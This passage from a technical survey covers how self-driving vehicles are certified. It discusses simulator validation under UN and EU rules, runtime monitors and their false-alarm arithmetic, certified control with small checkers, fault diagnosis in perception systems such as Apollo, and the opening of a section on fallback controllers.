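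Validation compares the simulator with the real world. The manufacturer chooses measures, such as how often a sensor detects an object or when the brakes engage, and sets thresholds for how closely simulated and real values must agree. The manufacturer may validate a single sensor model or the complete simulation.

Uncertainty characterisation estimates how the remaining uncertainties affect the final result, and the manufacturer then adds a suitable safety margin. Suppose track tests show that the real delivery vehicle stops on average 0.3 m farther along than the simulated one, with a standard deviation of 0.4 m. If the margin is the average difference plus two standard deviations, or 1.1 m, a simulated run that ends 1 m short of the pedestrian no longer counts as a pass.

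These requirements are sensible, but the regulation sets no numerical standard of accuracy. The manufacturer proposes the tolerance and argues that it is acceptable. The regulation also requires enough validation scenarios to ensure that the simulator performs the same way outside them, but no finite set of comparisons can establish this without further assumptions. The authority can audit the handbook and order its own physical tests.

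The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted global rules for self-driving cars on 24 June 2026, as The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports. The binding version is not yet in force, because a notice from the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's members six months from 30 July to object. Virtual testing tools must meet what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls "strict credibility criteria". Elliot London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* explains that the draft's criteria required manufacturers to document each toolset's purpose, limits, assumptions, numerical errors and sources of uncertainty, and to explain any differences between simulated and physical results. The draft did not prescribe a level of fidelity, only that quality should be in proportion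 to the risk. London, who works for the simulation company rFpro, suspects that this is because accuracy depends heavily on how each simulator is configured.

The UN rules go further on coverage. The passages that Foretellix quotes require manufacturers to state the method, measures and targets by which they judge coverage of the operational design domain, including its boundaries. Assessors then consider virtual, track and road tests together, so a manufacturer might use simulation to fill a gap in the track tests. But each manufacturer still picks its own measure, and it can easily reach a target of 100% if it measures coverage by pairs of settings.

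Regulators are still working out the details of virtual testing. A draft guidance document covers the credibility of simulations, and its editors planned to refine it for a September 2026 meeting, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). At a workshop in May on extending virtual testing to other vehicle rules, most participants wanted to start from the automated driving rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) reports that participants had not yet agreed on uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility. The EU regulation also sets no numbers for these.

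### Failures that nobody imagined

A more basic objection is that a simulator tests only the failures its programmers thought of. Kusnirakova and Buhnova (2023), in *Rethinking Certification for Higher Trust and Ethical Safeguarding of Autonomous Systems*, point out that a predefined set of tests can thoroughly examine only a limited part of what a vehicle may encounter. Sifakis and Harel add that existing coverage measures assume a precise model of the system under test, which nobody has for a city street. Generating tests at random has limited value because it only recombines elements the programmers supplied, so a simulator that contains no fallen power lines will never produce one, however many times it is run.

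Defenders of virtual certification reply that the scenario set can keep growing. Whenever a vehicle in service meets something new, engineers can add it to the simulator and test every later version against it. The EU regulation supports this process. If a manufacturer modifies its system because of a newly discovered and serious safety problem, it must report this within a month and describe any scenario it had not anticipated.

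Engineers can use service data to estimate how incomplete a scenario set is. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a formula, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, for the chance that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has seen before. It is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If a fleet logs a million unusual encounters, and 500 kinds of encounter occur only once, about one in 2,000 further encounters will be of a new kind. The result depends on how finely the engineers distinguish kinds, but a figure that does not fall as observations accumulate is a warning that the scenario set is far from complete.

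The strength of the reply depends on how the danger is distributed. If a few kinds of situation cause most of the risk, a fleet will soon encounter them and engineers can deal with them one by one. But suppose there are 10,000 kinds of fatal situation and each arises once in a billion hours, so that together they cause a death every 100,000 hours. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each working ten hours a day, would have a death about every ten days, and fixing the cause of each would remove only about one ten-thousandth of the original risk. Progress would be faster if the software generalised, so that a fix for one fallen cable also worked for other things hanging across the road, or if near misses, which are more common than deaths, revealed the same weaknesses.

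Anyone who gives this reply also concedes that the learning takes place on public roads. Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, concludes that the EU regulation never resolves the uncertainty at approval but keeps adjusting the technology and the rules afterwards, with the public as subjects of the experiment. This criticism is fair, though the arithmetic of testing leaves regulators few alternatives if they are to approve such vehicles at all. They can make the experiment safer by starting with a small fleet, low speeds and a narrow operational design domain. Fleet size matters because a new kind of accident recurs ten times as often with a thousand vehicles as with a hundred, while engineers need just as long to understand it and fix its cause.

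## Detecting a violation while the system runs

Testing cannot cover every situation a vehicle will meet, so a certificate may also rely on monitors that check the vehicle's behavior in service. Monitoring is easier than model checking because a monitor checks only the current run, not every possible run. A monitor also needs no model of the vehicle, only a record of events such as "stop requested" and "halted".

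### From a requirement to a monitor

Suppose the delivery vehicle must halt within 5 seconds of any stop request from its control centre. In temporal logic, engineers can write this as

G (request → F≤5 halted)

where G means "always" and F≤5 means "at some point in the next 5 seconds". Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, describe how a computer can turn such formulas into monitors that give one of three verdicts:

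- Satisfied: every possible continuation of the record meets the requirement.
- Violated: no possible continuation meets it.
- Undecided: some continuations meet it and others do not.

For a formula without deadlines, the computer builds two automata, one that accepts the runs that meet the requirement and one that accepts the runs that break it. In each, it marks the states from which the automaton can still accept a run. The monitor then follows both automata as events arrive. The verdict is "violated" when the first automaton can no longer be in a marked state, and "satisfied" when the second can no longer be in one. Formulas with deadlines need automata with clocks. In the worst case, the monitor's size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but Bauer and colleagues obtained monitors with fewer than 100 states and transitions for nearly all the formulas in a collection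 of common requirements.

For a single stop request, the finished monitor has four states and one clock, x:

| State | Verdict | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | undecided | a request sets x to 0 and leads to Stopping |
| Stopping | undecided | a halt while x ≤ 5 leads to Done; x passing 5 leads to Late |
| Done | satisfied | nothing |
| Late | violated | nothing |

Here are two runs in which the vehicle travels at 15 m/s, receives a request at 2.0 seconds and starts to brake 0.4 seconds later:

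| Time | Brakes deliver 5 m/s² | Verdict | Brakes deliver 3 m/s² | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | request arrives | undecided | request arrives | undecided |
| 2.4 s | braking begins | undecided | braking begins | undecided |
| 5.4 s | halted | satisfied | moving at 6 m/s | undecided |
| 7.1 s | halted | satisfied | moving at 0.9 m/s | violated |
| 7.4 s | halted | satisfied | halted | violated |

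In the second run, the verdict changes just after 7.0 seconds, although no event occurs then. *Efficient Monitoring of Timed Properties* (Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example in which the passage of time alone settles the verdict.

The original formula covers every request, so its monitor returns to Waiting after each successful stop. It never reports "satisfied", because a later request could still go wrong, so on a healthy vehicle it never reaches a verdict. Some requirements stay undecided on every vehicle, such as "the vehicle keeps returning to the depot forever". *Time for Timed Monitorability* (Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues, 2025) proves that a computer can recognise such requirements in advance if engineers supply them as deterministic timed automata, which have clocks and never allow a choice between two moves. The computer can also calculate the shortest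 time before a verdict could arrive. But *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) points out that a requirement can pass this kind of check even though some runs never produce a verdict.

The alarm about the weak brakes comes only 0.4 seconds before the vehicle stops. It is late because the definition allows for every continuation, including physically impossible ones. A monitor with a built-in braking limit of 5 m/s² could raise the alarm just after 6.4 seconds, when the vehicle is still moving at 3 m/s and has 0.6 seconds left to stop. If the monitor measured the actual braking, it could raise the alarm soon after 2.4 seconds.

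### What an alarm justifies

A monitor that measures the brakes checks an assumption behind the safety proof rather than the safety requirement itself. Rushby discusses both kinds of monitoring and a third, which looks for behaviour that never occurred in testing.

An alarm that a safety requirement has been violated is the most definite sign of trouble, since the system has done something it must never do. The alarm justifies intervening at once, but it may come too late. Rushby sees little benefit in monitoring the requirements of individual program units, because developers of critical software already test those thoroughly. In the A340 that ran short of fuel in two tanks, the requirements themselves were faulty. Rushby recommends monitoring properties taken from the safety argument for the whole system.

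An alarm that an assumption has been violated justifies moving the system to conditions the certificate still covers, even if nothing dangerous has happened yet. If the delivery vehicle's brakes can slow it at only 3 m/s², a speed limit of 11.9 m/s would let it stop within the original 28.5 m and meet the 5-second deadline. Slowing down is enough if the certificate covers braking this weak at that speed.

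An alarm about unfamiliar behaviour justifies the weakest response. During testing, a tool can record the order in which the software performs its steps, or relations between variables that always held, and the monitor then reports any departure from these. Rushby prefers learning the normal pattern from tests to deriving it from the program's code, because a pattern derived from the code would include any mistakes in it. A departure can be a real error or a harmless situation that no test covered. If it is more likely to be harmless, Rushby suggests only logging it, which also helps engineers decide what to test next.

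Acting on such an alarm can be dangerous. On 12 May 1997, the display system of an American Airlines Airbus A300 measured a roll of more than 40 degrees per second. Its designers had considered this implausible, so the system reset and the displays went blank. The measurement was correct, and the pilots lost their instruments while recovering from a major upset.

### Checking learned perception

With no formula for what an image shows, a monitor of a perception network has to look for indirect signs of error.

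One sign of a violation is an input unlike the training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that measures four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy, which reflects how varied the pixels are. If any of these is more extreme than in almost all the training images, the monitor rejects the image. This can catch a camera dazzled by the sun, but not an ordinary-looking image that the network gets wrong. For those errors, a second monitor compares the network's internal signals with the signals that accompanied correct answers in training. A third checks measurements such as position against the operational design domain.

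Another sign of a violation is disagreement between sensors, as with the dirty camera and the radar, or between moments, as when a pedestrian disappears from one frame and reappears in the next. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a system that compares the outputs of different perception networks and separately flags unfamiliar scenes. The system's first evaluation was only qualitative. Comparing networks also cannot reveal an error they share.

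A monitor can also add up small departures over time and raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applied this method to software that predicts how other road users will move. When the monitor had little information about what the change would look like, the false-alarm rate stayed stable, but the average detection delay rose from 8.2 to 12.4 time steps.

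#### Choosing a threshold

Most of these checks produce a score and trigger an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. Conformal prediction sets the threshold so that false alarms stay below a stated rate. Suppose the delivery vehicle's developers record 99 successful deliveries and note the highest score in each. To limit false alarms to 5% of successful deliveries, they set the threshold at the 95th-lowest of the 99 scores. When the highest score from a new successful delivery is ranked with these 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, and five of them are above the threshold.

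*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) and *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) use this method to bound the chance that a monitor raises any false alarm during a successful robot run. The bound holds for any distribution of scores, so it avoids the doubtful assumption that errors are normally distributed, but it does assume that the new run comes from the same mix of conditions as the recorded ones. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that the guarantee does not strictly hold in deployment, because sensors drift, hardware wears and surroundings change. However, *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) found that scores on successful runs looked similar for familiar and new tasks, which suggests that the thresholds also work well on new tasks in practice.

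The bound covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raises an alarm would satisfy it. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) instead sets the threshold from recorded errors, which limits the share of dangers that the monitor misses. A stricter limit on misses can cause more false alarms.

### Two controlled evaluations

Dario and colleagues tested their three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images from a dataset called LARD and tested it on 2,212 others, which showed 79 new runways. The network made an error on 20.2% of the test images. The following percentages come from their results:

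| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught | Rejected images that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | 20.5% | 23% | 22% |
| Unfamiliar input | 19.1% | 20% | 21% |
| Internal signals | 10.6% | 20% | 38% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 24% |

If a monitor rejected images at random, the system would have been wrong on about 20% of the rejected images. The first two monitors did barely better than chance. Using all three discarded two-fifths of the input but reduced the error rate among the accepted images only from 20.2% to 17.7%.

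This comparison is a little unfair to the first monitor, because an aircraft outside its approved approach path should not rely on the network even when the network is right. The unfamiliar-input monitor was also deliberately simple, and it did better on images that the researchers had damaged. Under the heaviest noise, the network failed on 82% of images and the monitor rejected all of them, which was reasonable. But under the lightest frosted-glass blur, the monitor caught only about a fifth of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

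*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tests whether looking at several frames in a row helps a monitor detect a network's misses. The monitored network finds road users with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The monitor summarises the network's internal signals over four frames, which span 1.5 seconds, and estimates whether the network has just missed something. The test data were 6,019 frames from nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes. In 15% of these frames, the network had missed at least one road user in the corridor ahead.

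When the four-frame monitor was set to detect 95% of the frames with a missed object, it also raised false alarms on 75.9% of the good frames. A similar monitor that looked at single frames raised them on 81.8%. At 50% detection, the four-frame monitor still raised false alarms on 23.9% of the good frames. The network's own confidence predicted missed objects worse than chance, probably because crowded scenes contain both more objects to miss and more objects that the network recognises with high confidence.

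The extra frames therefore help only slightly. At 95% detection, about 18% of the alarms are correct, compared with 15% for alarms raised at random. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as an additional signal that needs little computation, rather than a standalone safety mechanism. They tested one network on one dataset, so other monitors may do better.

### Making the controller prove its case

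*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) argues that this difficulty is built into the usual design. A good monitor must be simple enough to verify, intervene whenever there is danger, and otherwise leave the vehicle alone. The last two requirements call for sophisticated perception, which makes the monitor too complex to verify. In snow, for example, a monitor that brakes for every nearby lidar reflection will stop for snowflakes, while one that ignores scattered reflections may miss a fallen branch.

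Their solution is to make the main controller supply the evidence. With each proposed action, it must send a runtime certificate to a small checker. The certificate contains the action, sensor readings that support it and, where necessary, an interpretation of those readings. If the evidence is inadequate, the checker blocks the action or substitutes a safer one. The controller can use any method, including a neural network, to find the evidence, because checking it is much easier than finding it. The sensors sign their readings so that the controller cannot invent or alter them.

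#### The lidar trial

Each lidar point marks where a laser pulse hit something, so the line from the sensor to that point was clear. To continue driving, the controller must submit a set of points that passes three tests:

- Every point lies at or beyond the stopping distance.
- The points extend across the whole width and height of the lane ahead.
- The gaps between neighbouring points are no larger than a set limit.

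If the gaps between points are at most 20 cm wide and 30 cm high, any nearer object that is both wider and taller than a gap of that size would have blocked at least one pulse. The controller can leave out the points on snowflakes because the remaining points are close enough together. If it leaves out the points on a real obstacle, it creates a gap that is too large.

Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car, using falling scraps of paper to simulate snow. The controller filtered out the paper, and the checker let the car continue. They then altered the controller so that it also filtered out thin obstacles, with plastic cables standing in for branches. The checker detected the gap and blocked the action.

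The checker had 32 lines of code and the controller had 2,162. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, since only 98 of the controller's lines were outside general-purpose libraries. But the checker was small enough for the researchers to prove it correct by hand, and the difference in size would be far greater for a controller with a large neural network.

#### The lane-following trials

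For lane following, the controller submits a camera image and two curves as its estimate of the lane lines. The checker tests whether the curves are parallel and the right distance apart, and whether they match visible markings in the image. Jackson and colleagues ran the checker on recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. It caught several wrong lane lines, which openpilot itself corrected within a few seconds. It failed to confirm the lane when queuing cars hid the lines or the paint had faded. Each check took about 0.18 seconds, too slow for use on the road.

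On the model car, the researchers put extra tape on the floor to mislead a simple lane detector, and the checker rejected the wrong lines every time. They also raised one strip of tape on a platform, so that it still looked like a lane line in the camera image. A version of the checker that required lidar points on the lines to be at ground level rejected the raised strip.

These trials show that the idea can work, but they do not provide detection or false-alarm rates. The researchers also did not verify the lane checkers' code.

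#### What the checker must still trust

The safety argument still depends on the sensors, the brakes and steering, and the low-level software that operates them. In the lidar trial, the sensor did not sign its readings, so a faulty controller could have invented points. Separate timing tests suggest that this can be fixed, because signing and verifying 100 points with a shared secret took 1.4 milliseconds. In the trial with the raised tape, the controller gave no evidence for its calculation of where the ground was, so the checker had to accept the calculation without verifying it.

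Even a perfect checker establishes only what its tests cover. The lidar tests do not rule out a tall, thin pole, and they cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock. They also show only that the lane is clear now, so they cannot predict that a child is about to run into it.

### When violations are rare

Suppose a monitor detects 99% of violations and raises a false alarm in 1% of the hours without one. If a violation occurs in one hour out of 10,000, a million hours of driving produce these results:

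- 100 hours contain a violation, and the monitor detects 99 of them.
- 999,900 hours contain no violation, and the monitor raises a false alarm in 9,999 of them.

There are about 100 false alarms for each true one, so an alarm has about a 1% chance of being real. Detecting more violations would hardly change this, since even perfect detection would add just one true alarm. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one per 10,000 hours.

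Test data can hide this problem. The networks in the two evaluations made errors on 15% to 20% of the images or frames, so even random alarms would have been right that often. The unit of time also matters. A monitor that checks ten frames a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so to raise a false alarm in only 1% of hours, it can raise only about one per 3.6 million frames. A bound on false alarms per run, like those for the robots, is therefore much more useful than the same percentage per frame.

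Requiring two monitors to agree would help if their false alarms were independent. If their misses were independent too, two monitors like the one above would produce about 98 true alarms and 100 false ones in a million hours. But the same patch of fog may trigger both, just as several of the students' programs failed on the same hard input. The developer could instead make the monitor wait until an alarm has lasted a second, but by then the delivery vehicle would have travelled another 15 m.

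If an alarm has a 1% chance of being real, intervening is worthwhile when the harm it prevents in a real violation is more than about 100 times the harm it causes in a false alarm. Slowing down on an empty street easily meets this condition, because a false alarm only makes a parcel slightly late, but braking hard in front of a lorry may not. The harm from calling a human operator is less obvious. A fleet of 100 vehicles, each working ten hours a day, would send the operator about ten false alarms a day and a real one every ten days, and someone who has dismissed a hundred alarms in a row may well dismiss the next, even if it is real.

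## Finding the faulty component

An alarm shows that something is wrong, but often not which component is faulty. If the delivery vehicle's camera and radar disagree about a parked van, either could be at fault, and the vehicle has to identify which one before it can safely continue using the other. Engineers call this fault identification, or diagnosis.

### Conflicts and diagnoses

*A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) gave the task of finding faulty components a general mathematical form. Engineers first describe how each component behaves when healthy. If the observations contradict that description, at least one component is faulty. A conflict is a set of components that cannot all be healthy, given the observations. Reiter proved that the possible diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts. A hitting set contains at least one member of every conflict,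 and it is minimal if removing any member would leave some conflict without one.

Suppose the delivery vehicle also has a lidar, and each healthy sensor measures distance to within 1 m. The camera puts the van at 50 m, while the lidar and the radar both put it at 40 m. Two healthy sensors can differ by at most 2 m, so there are two conflicts: {camera, lidar} and {camera, radar}. The lidar and the radar agree, so they form no conflict. This leaves two diagnoses:

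- The camera is faulty.
- The lidar and the radar are both faulty, and happen to agree.

Reiter's rule excludes {camera, lidar}, because a faulty camera alone explains all the observations. It does not rank the two remaining diagnoses, {camera} and {lidar, radar}, since neither contains the other. The usual preference for the smaller one assumes that components fail independently. If each sensor is wrong in one scene out of 1,000, a faulty camera is about a thousand times as likely as a faulty lidar and a faulty radar together. But if some reflective surface makes both the lidar and the radar wrong in one scene out of 10,000, the ratio falls to about ten.

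Without the radar, the only conflict is {camera, lidar}, and the diagnoses are {camera} and {lidar}. They are equally small, so the vehicle can detect the fault but not locate it. The original vehicle, with a camera and a radar, has the same problem, so it needs its wheel speed as a third source of information to find out which sensor is wrong.

Correct outputs can also help locate a fault. In one of Reiter's examples, three multipliers each compute 3 × 2. One adder sums the first and second products, and another sums the second and third. Both sums should be 12, but the first is 10. The second multiplier contributes to the wrong sum, but it cannot be the only faulty component, because its error would have changed the other sum too. If only one component is faulty, it must be the first multiplier or the first adder.

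This method needs no statistics on past failures, which is useful for a new kind of vehicle, but it depends on a complete description of the vehicle. Hamscher and Davis (1987), in *Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting*, considered diagnosis largely solved for simple, static devices. They saw problems with devices that are complex or change over time, and with components that fail in ways the diagnostic program does not cover. For example, if the clock that timestamps the camera's images slips by 0.2 seconds, a vehicle moving at 15 m/s will misjudge distances by 3 m. If the engineers left the clock out of the description, the program will identify the camera as faulty, and replacing the camera will not correct the error.

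### When a fault can be located

A system is diagnosable if the available evidence is always enough to identify the fault. Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966), in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, studied this property for computers that test one another. In their model, as Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020) describe it in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, healthy units report their test results correctly, faulty units may report anything, and a trusted outside observer collects the reports. The system is t-diagnosable if the observer can always identify all the faulty units when there are at most t of them.

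Identifying up to t faulty units requires at least 2t + 1 units in total. Suppose there are only 2t, in two groups of t, and every test within a group passes while every test between the groups fails. Either group could be the faulty one, and the observer cannot tell which. The camera and the lidar are the simplest case, with t = 1. The requirement is lower than the 3f + 1 participants needed for agreement without signatures, because a trusted observer sees all the reports and faulty units cannot send different versions to different listeners.

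Locating faults requires the right tests as well as enough units. Suppose five units form a ring, and each tests only the next. If unit 5 reports a fault in unit 1 and all other tests pass, unit 1 may be the only faulty unit. But unit 2 may be faulty too, since only unit 1 tests it. The ring can therefore locate one fault but not two, although five units could locate two with more tests. To locate up to t faults, each unit needs at least t testers, and the tests must also connect every large group of units to enough units outside it.

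Sampath and colleagues introduced another definition in 1995, for faults that take time to show. They model the system as a machine with finitely many states and call it diagnosable if every fault can be detected within a finite number of subsequent events. Suppose a valve in the delivery vehicle's emergency brake jams. If the vehicle can keep making deliveries without using that brake, the jam may never be detected, and the system is not diagnosable. If the controller tests the brake before each delivery, it will detect the jam at the next test.

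Diagnosability can depend on how the system is controlled. In *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems*, Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis (1998) criticise designing the controller and the diagnostic program separately, and present a method for designing them together. Diagnosability still guarantees only that a fault will be detected within finitely many events, which is weak assurance for a certifier because detection could come after an accident. A useful requirement would also set a deadline for detection.

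### The Apollo experiments

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) applies these ideas to obstacle detection in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. The paper represents the system as a diagnostic graph, which links each test to the failures that could affect its result. The graph can also include known relations, such as "if a detector's output is wrong, the detector has failed".

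Apollo has separate detectors for lidar, camera and radar, and a fusion program that combines their results. Each of these four modules outputs a list of obstacles, which can be wrong in three ways: an obstacle is missing or imaginary, is more than 2.5 m out of place, or is mislabeled, such as a cyclist labeled "car". The researchers compared six pairs of outputs for each kind of error, which gave 18 tests.

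The number of failures such a graph can locate depends on how reliable the tests are. If a test fails whenever either of the two outputs it compares is wrong, the graph guarantees a correct diagnosis for up to five simultaneous failures. If a test may pass when both outputs are wrong in the same way, the guarantee covers only up to three. If a test may pass even when only one output is wrong, there is no guarantee.

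#### Three kinds of algorithm

Antonante and colleagues tried three ways to infer the failures from the test results.

The deterministic algorithm finds the smallest number of failures that would account for every failed test. It ignores tests that passed, on the assumption that a pass may be mistaken.

The probabilistic algorithm learns from examples how often each test detects a failure and how often it raises a false alarm, then looks for the most probable combination of failures. Suppose a test that compares two sensors has a 90% chance of detecting a failure in either, and a 2% chance of a false alarm for each healthy one. If only the camera has failed, the test passes with probability

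(1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.02) = 0.098

and fails with probability 0.902. If both sensors are healthy, it fails with probability 1 − 0.98², or about 0.04. But if each sensor is faulty only 1% of the time, a single failed test is still about four times as likely to be a false alarm as a camera failure. With three sensors, if both tests involving the camera fail and the third passes, a camera failure becomes about five times as likely as two false alarms.

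The third approach trains a graph neural network, which passes information along the links of a graph, to predict the failures directly from the test results.

#### Accuracy

The researchers ran Apollo in a driving simulator through ten difficult scenarios, including a pedestrian hidden by a parked truck, an overturned truck in the lane and two turkeys on the road. They varied the weather and the time of day. The simulator had the true position of every obstacle, so it could supply the correct diagnosis. They used 165 of the 1,650 snapshots for the final test.

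They also tried two simple rules. One blames everything that a failed test covers. The other blames the less reliable source, using a fixed ranking with radar first, then fusion, lidar and camera. The table shows the percentage of correct labels, where each label states whether a particular failure is present:

| Method | Outputs | Modules | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | 96.72 | 83.03 | 93.30 |
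| Best neural network | 96.46 | 81.97 | 92.84 |
| Fixed ranking | 94.65 | 85.61 | 92.39 |
| Deterministic | 93.69 | 83.18 | 91.06 |
| Blame everything | 89.09 | 72.12 | 84.85 |

The probabilistic algorithm scored highest overall, but it got only 24 more of the 2,640 labels right than the fixed ranking did, and the ranking was better at identifying the faulty module. The percentages also make every method look better than it is, because most labels were "no failure". Calculating from the published figures gives only 146 real failures among the 1,980 output labels, so a monitor that never reported a failure would have scored 92.6% on them. The probabilistic algorithm found 98 of the 146 and reported 17 failures that had not occurred.

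The simple rules were better at detecting that something was wrong, with 89% accuracy against 77% for the probabilistic algorithm, which sometimes classifies a failed test as a false alarm. A vehicle could therefore treat any failed test as an alarm and use the probabilistic algorithm to locate the fault. Comparing two successive snapshots raised overall accuracy only slightly, to 93.60%.

A more basic limitation is that the experiment counted a module as faulty whenever its output was wrong. If the camera detector misses a truck and the fusion program then leaves the truck out too, both count as faulty, even if only the camera detector needs repair. The results show how well the algorithms find wrong outputs, which is easier than finding the original cause.

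#### Warning time

In another scenario, which was not part of the algorithms' training, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it but the camera did not, so the monitor raised an alarm and correctly identified the camera as faulty, 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 m/s and could have stopped in 1.4 seconds, but the monitor had no control over the brakes. Over ten runs in different light and weather, the average warning time was 7.54 seconds, with no false alarms. The algorithm takes less than a millisecond per snapshot.

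As the car approached, however, the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. The lidar detector also missed the deer, so its output matched the camera's and the alarm stopped until the radar picked up the deer again. A vehicle that resumed driving whenever the alarm stopped would have accelerated towards the deer. Antonante and colleagues suggest a test that takes into account that an obstacle is unlikely to vanish just because it has left a sensor's view.

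#### Later work

A fault in one component also sets off the checks on every component that depends on it. *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) presents a framework that uses a map of these dependencies to ignore the secondary alarms and identify the component directly affected. The paper reports tests on automated shuttles. In one test, the localisation program still briefly showed an error because one of its checks detected the fault before the faulty component's own check did.

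*A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) predicts what the perception program would report under each possible fault, and uses the robot's control inputs to make the faults easier to tell apart. Suppose a vehicle's camera reports that a van is 50 m away when it is actually 40 m away. The camera may be adding 10 m to every distance or overstating every distance by a quarter. If the vehicle drives forward until the van is 20 m away, the camera will report 30 m in the first case and 25 m in the second.

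The severity of a failure also matters, since missing a car in the opposite lane of a divided road is less urgent than missing a pedestrian ahead. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) starts from an identified failure, generates plausible versions of the true scene, and estimates how much riskier the planned path would be in those scenes. The complete monitor had not yet been tested in a vehicle that reacts to its warnings.

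### Contracts and simulated crashes

Contracts offer another way to locate a fault, because they state what each component should have done. *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems* (Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, 2024) tested this on InterFuser, an AI driving program, in simulated motorway traffic. The 288 runs covered 144 traffic patterns, each in two kinds of weather, and 62 runs ended in a crash.

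The perception contract required InterFuser to place other cars in the correct lane and within 2 m of their true positions. The control contract required it to brake whenever it estimated that a car ahead was within the stopping distance plus 1 m. The control program could therefore meet its contract even if perception gave it wrong positions.

The perception contract failed at some point in 169 runs and the control contract in 127, so most violations did not lead to a crash. To find the violations that mattered, Goyal and colleagues looked only at the last unbroken stretch of danger before each crash. In those stretches, the perception contract failed in 58 crashes and the control contract in 52, including 51 in which both failed. In the three remaining crashes, another car had hit the test car and dragged it along, which the researchers' definition wrongly counted as a frontal collision.

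The researchers then divided control into a planner, which calculates how far the car can safely drive, and a decision program, which applies the brakes. Of the 52 crashes with a control violation, the planner broke its contract in 49, the decision program in 44, and both in 41. A developer can learn from this that InterFuser sometimes fails to brake even when its planner has found a danger, which is much more specific than knowing that control failed.

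But a broken contract is not necessarily the cause of a crash. In 61 of the 62 crashes, the car had no room to stop at any point in that last stretch. Many of these crashes may have been unavoidable by then, for example because another car had cut in. InterFuser's range may also have contributed. It detects nothing beyond 20 m, and at the researchers' assumed braking of 4.6 m/s², a car can stop within that distance only from speeds up to about 13.6 m/s (49 km/h). At motorway speed, the car could therefore be unable to stop for a stationary vehicle even if every component kept its contract.

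The method also depends on the true position of every car, which the simulator provides. A vehicle on the road has no such reference, so it cannot check the perception contract directly and must instead compare its sensors with one another.

### How precise a diagnosis needs to be

Rushby argues that much research on diagnosis aims for more precision than a running system can use. NASA's Faultfinder, an early diagnostic program for jet engines, covered many possible faults but only four responses: leave the engine alone, throttle it back, shut it down or set off its fire extinguisher. If every remaining diagnosis calls for a shutdown, there is no reason to keep the engine running while a computer works out which part has broken. Rushby therefore proposes searching for the diagnosis and the remedy together.

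The same reasoning applies to the Boeing 777 whose air data unit restarted with two faulty accelerometers. Rushby suggests that the autopilot could have switched to another source of air data without anyone having to identify the faulty accelerometers. If the delivery vehicle's certificate requires a stop whenever any sensor fails, it makes no difference whether the camera or the radar is wrong. It does matter if the certificate allows the vehicle to continue on radar alone, because a vehicle that cannot locate the fault then has to stop when it might have carried on. These stops prevent some deliveries but do not reduce safety, provided that stopping is safe. A wrong diagnosis is more dangerous when it leads to a harmful action, as when a Cruise robotaxi misjudged a collision in San Francisco in 2023 and pulled over instead of staying where it was.

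Rushby's argument is convincing for the seconds after an alarm, but others need the diagnosis later. Antonante and colleagues point out that designers use fault statistics to decide which components to improve, and that regulators may need to trace the steps that led to an accident and determine who was responsible. The car should brake whether the fault is in InterFuser's planner or its decision program, but the developers need to know which program to repair. If different companies supply the camera and the radar, liability may also depend on which one failed.

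The vehicle can act on a rough diagnosis at once and leave the precise one to engineers, who have weeks and much larger computers. The engineers will need the sensor readings, test results and software versions from before the alarm, just as the developers of a language-model agent need a record of its steps to find the one that went wrong. The vehicle must save this data before it tries any remedy, because a restart that clears a fault can also erase evidence of its cause.

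## Fallback controllers, restarts and safe stops

When a monitor raises an alarm, something still has to drive the vehicle, and the usual planner may be the part that has failed. The Simplex architecture, which control engineers proposed in the 1990s to solve this problem, combines an unverified advanced controller, a simpler fallback that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers call such designs runtime assurance. The safety argument covers only the monitor, the switch and the fallback, so developers can improve the advanced controller without redoing it.

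### Switching while recovery is still possible

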